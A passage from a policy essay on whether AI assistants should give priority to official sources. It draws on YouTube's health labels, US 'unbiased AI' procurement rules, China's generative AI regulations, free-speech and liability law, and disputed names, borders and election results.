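Sven Bernecker, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Scientific American that favouring established sources would reinforce existing power in medicine and hide disagreement about what the research means. Wen-Ying Sylvia Chou, who served on the expert panel, said its members had "struggled" with the idea of consensus because powerful institutions have a history of excluding some groups and ideas. YouTube still showed the ordinary search results below a separate section of chosen videos, but an assistant that gives a single answer offers no other results.

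Few studies have tested the labels directly. *The Quality of MitraClip™ Content on YouTube* (Nus, Sledge and colleagues, 2023) compared 32 videos about a device for repairing a leaking heart valve. The nine labelled videos scored 4.11 out of 5 for quality and the others 3.12, but the labelled videos did not attract more views per day. The sample was small, and three medical students did the scoring. Videos aimed at clinicians also scored higher than those aimed at patients, so the labelled videos may have scored higher partly because more of them were academic lectures.

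A professional licence alone is a weak guide to whether evidence supports what someone says. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality of Evidence of and Engagement With Video Medical Claims*, examined 309 popular YouTube videos about cancer and diabetes, all by health professionals. In 62.5% of them, the main claim had little or no evidence behind it. YouTube relies heavily on licences when it assesses individual applicants for its label, but the researchers didn't select videos by label, so this figure isn't an error rate for labelled channels.

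People may also not know what a label means. *Virtual lab coats* describes two experiments, with 525 and 590 participants, in which verification badges on social media posts had no clear effect on credibility until the researchers explained them. Science Feedback's *Use of information panels on YouTube videos containing misinformation* covers panels that link videos on certain topics to official pages. Only 37% of 940 misleading videos had one, and YouTube had not published how often people clicked on them.

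Google has since cited its verification of medical channels to defend its AI search summaries. In a study of more than 50,000 health searches in Germany, the summaries cited YouTube more than any other source, according to Patient Safety Learning. It received 4.43% of citations, well ahead of any government health site. Google replied that 96% of the 25 most cited videos came from verified medical channels, but TechSpot notes that those 25 received less than 1% of the citations to YouTube. Google also owns YouTube, so it has a commercial interest in which sources its summaries cite.

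### "Unbiased AI" as a condition of purchase

In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told US federal agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models. His memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carried out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" in government.

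The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

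Vendors must provide documentation about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask how training affects factual accuracy, what instructions the model follows when sources conflict, and whether it can cite sources. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

M-26-04 doesn't name any source as authoritative. An assistant could comply by explaining that a health agency's new position conflicts with the evidence. But officials at that agency might decide whether the answer was truthful, and a vendor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to avoid the conflict.

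In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have required vendors to check their systems regularly against "verified factual sources". The draft did not define that term. The government could also have tested a system's truthfulness with its own questions and kept the questions, data and methods secret, so a vendor might never have learned which source supplied the "correct" answer. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) welcomed the draft's provisions on human oversight but warned that its broad scope could suppress practices that protect the public.

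GSA's June revision gives vendors more protection, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The government would have to notify a vendor of a violation in writing, explain its basis and allow the vendor to fix it before holding the vendor liable for the costs of a cancelled contract. The revision also drops "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. Members of the public would not gain a similar right to challenge the AI's answers.

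The Washington Examiner reports that Vought defends the memorandum as a way of "increasing trust" in AI (*OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political*). A buyer can reasonably specify what it wants, and people who use a benefits office's assistant should not have to wonder whether its developer has given it a political slant.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the memorandum. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls it a good starting point but too weak. Vendors evaluate their own models and usually receive the complaints, and agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok notes that the government kept expanding its use of xAI's Grok after civil society groups documented it repeating Holocaust denial talking points. Others worry that the government will enforce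 the rules too selectively. Government Executive's *White House instructs agencies to stop using 'biased' AI* cites experts who fear that excluding models for contradicting the administration's policies could harm free speech.

Independent testing with published questions would partly answer both objections. Hickok also doubts that a language model can establish whether a statement is true. That doubt is too broad for an assistant that can look up a fee in an official record, but it is a fair objection to a contract that requires truthfulness on disputed subjects without specifying how anyone will judge it.

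### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services offered to the general public took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. An early draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version requires only that providers take effective measures to improve accuracy, so the duty to be accurate is looser than the political prohibitions.

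Technical guidance from February 2024 added numerical thresholds. Developers should check samples from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics.

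China also approves news sources by name. Websites that republish news must take it from sources on an official list. The 2021 edition had 1,358 entries and left out Caixin, a financial news group known for its investigations. Rules on synthetic media that took effect in January 2023 refer to the same approved sources for news made with AI.

Regulators gain the most from these rules. Users can complain to the provider or the authorities. But a company has little chance of overturning a political decision in court, because Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party. Assistants omit evidence about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 instead of presenting it as an attributed minority view.

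In Singapore, a minister who considers a statement false can order someone to publish a correction next to it. The recipient can ask the minister to cancel the order and then appeal to the High Court, but the correction normally has to stay up in the meantime. Readers can still see both versions, but the minister decides first which is true.

### Free speech and government pressure

A US law requiring every assistant to prefer official sources would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as suppress it. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated the way social media companies select and arrange posts as expression. Courts have not settled whether a language model's answers receive the same protection.

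Courts are more lenient when a law requires businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services. A required notice that an answer comes from AI might qualify, but a duty to repeat the CDC's position on vaccines would not, because the position is controversial and has nothing to do with the AI company's service. The government does require broadcasters to carry national emergency alerts, but these are rare, and broadcasters have less constitutional protection than most speakers.

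A government has more freedom when it buys an AI assistant for its own services, because it can choose what those services tell people. But in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make organisations adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. By analogy, an agency could probably choose the sources for its own benefits assistant but could not use the contract to control the public version of ChatGPT.

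Officials can also influence a company without a contract or a law. YouTube announced its health labels days after President Biden accused social media companies of "killing people" by spreading falsehoods about vaccines. The timing doesn't show that he caused the decision, because the expert project YouTube had funded was already complete or nearly so. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. Proving coercion is difficult. In Murthy v. Missouri, decided the same year, people who sued over federal pressure on social media companies lost because they couldn't show a sufficient link between the officials' actions and any injury they were likely to suffer in the future. A public log of officials' requests to AI companies would give future challengers better evidence.

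### Who is liable for a wrong answer?

In 1986 Charles Richmond, a former welder for the US Navy, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office gave him an outdated rule. He followed it, earned too much and lost six months of payments. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against him, because an agency can't pay money that Congress hasn't authorised, whatever its staff told the claimant.

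Someone who relied on an outdated record in a federal feed could be unable to recover their losses, because the law that allows people to sue the US government for negligence excludes most claims based on misrepresentation. Calling a source authoritative therefore doesn't mean the government will compensate people for errors in it.

Companies have less protection. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. But that chatbot was describing the airline's own prices, while a general assistant would be describing a government's rules. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from many claims over information that others provide. It may protect an assistant that reproduces an official record better than one that explains the record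 in its own words, though courts have not clearly settled this.

New EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. They deal with injury and damage to property or data, so they won't help someone who merely misses a benefit deadline.

A fair rule would hold the agency responsible for errors in its record, and the AI company responsible if the record was right but the assistant's answer was wrong. Stored copies of the assistant's query and the feed's reply would often show which had happened. Agencies can also avoid punishing people for relying on official mistakes. Since 2021 the US tax authority has generally waived penalties for taxpayers who reasonably relied on one of its published FAQs in good faith, although they still owe the tax. It could do the same for taxpayers who rely on a feed.

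### When official sources disagree

An official source may be authoritative about its own rule without answering the user's question. At the start of 2026, the minimum wage was $7.25 an hour under federal law, $17.13 in Washington State and $21.30 in Seattle. Most workers in Seattle were entitled to the city's rate. An assistant that always put national sources first would have given them the federal rate, about a third of what they were owed.

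Sometimes two rules conflict without one replacing the other. Colorado lets adults buy cannabis for recreational use, while federal law prohibits it. A useful answer has to include both, particularly for someone who works for the federal government or isn't a US citizen.

Official judgements can conflict too. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations because they no longer trusted CDC's. Listing only federal servers in a registry would exclude the states' recommendations and settle the disagreement in CDC's favour. Registries should therefore accept state and local sources and record the area and subject over which each has authority.

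### Limiting priority to facts that a government sets

Official priority would be less dangerous if it were limited to facts that a government sets, such as fees, deadlines and legal entitlements. An assistant would treat the official record as decisive for these. It would present a measurement or judgement as evidence from a named body, with its date, and mention strong evidence against it. For example, it would state the British passport fee as a plain fact, describe an unemployment rate as the statistics office's estimate, and answer a question about vaccines and autism from the research as a whole. This limit would have helped with Argentina's false inflation figures, and governments would still have reason to publish a feed of fees.

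Some facts belong to more than one kind. US Social Security payments rose by 2.8% in January 2026 because the law ties them to a price index. The government sets that increase, so it is a fact even if the index understated inflation. An assistant should state 2.8% plainly when someone asks how much their payment went up, but give an attributed estimate when someone asks how much prices rose. It therefore has to classify the question, and a label on the dataset won't be enough.

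A government cannot escape the limit by putting a judgement into law. If a legislature declared a vaccine unsafe, that could settle whether clinics were allowed to give it, but not whether it harmed anyone. Even on questions about what the rules are, an agency's record should be decisive only while it matches the law as courts interpret it, as the ruling on Pennsylvania's misdated ballots showed.

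Attribution can also mislead if an assistant pairs every official figure with a competing one. For most statistics the official estimate is the best available, so an assistant should normally give it without looking for a source that disagrees. Weather warnings are also judgements, but an assistant should show them at once and name the weather service. It can put a warning at the top of an answer without treating the forecast as certain.

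The main drawback of the limit is that someone, usually the AI company, would have to decide when contrary evidence is strong enough to mention. The limit therefore reduces governments' power partly by leaving more of it with companies. Published criteria and competition between assistants would help, but neither would give researchers a right of appeal when an assistant ignores their work. Nobody seems to have tested whether assistants can apply the distinction consistently.

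### Disputed places and elections

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". Google, whose policy is to follow official sources for such names, changed its maps after the government updated its database. Users in the United States saw the new name, those in Mexico saw the old one, and most others saw both. The US government can decide what its own agencies call the gulf, but not what Mexico calls it. An assistant should explain who uses which name rather than treat one database as authoritative for everybody.

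Borders are harder because governments make conflicting official claims about the same territory. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir and publish official maps that reflect their claims. If an assistant gave priority to the user's own government, people in Delhi and Lahore would get contradictory answers, each with an official source. The assistant would be more accurate if it said which country controls each part and which countries claim it. But Indian law makes it an offence to publish maps that differ from the official version, so a company may have to choose between giving that answer and doing business in India.

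An election result involves both an official declaration and a count of votes. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner with about 51% of the vote but did not publish results for each polling station. The opposition collected copies of tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, and these showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by more than two to one. The council's declaration had legal force, but it couldn't change how many votes each man received. An assistant should report that the council declared Maduro the winner and that the available tally sheets contradict it.

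The US presidential election of 2020 is a much easier case. The states certified the results, courts rejected the challenges, and recounts and audits in disputed states confirmed that Joe Biden had won. The certified result matches the count, so an assistant can answer without presenting Trump's objection as a competing result, even on a site like America.gov that his administration runs.
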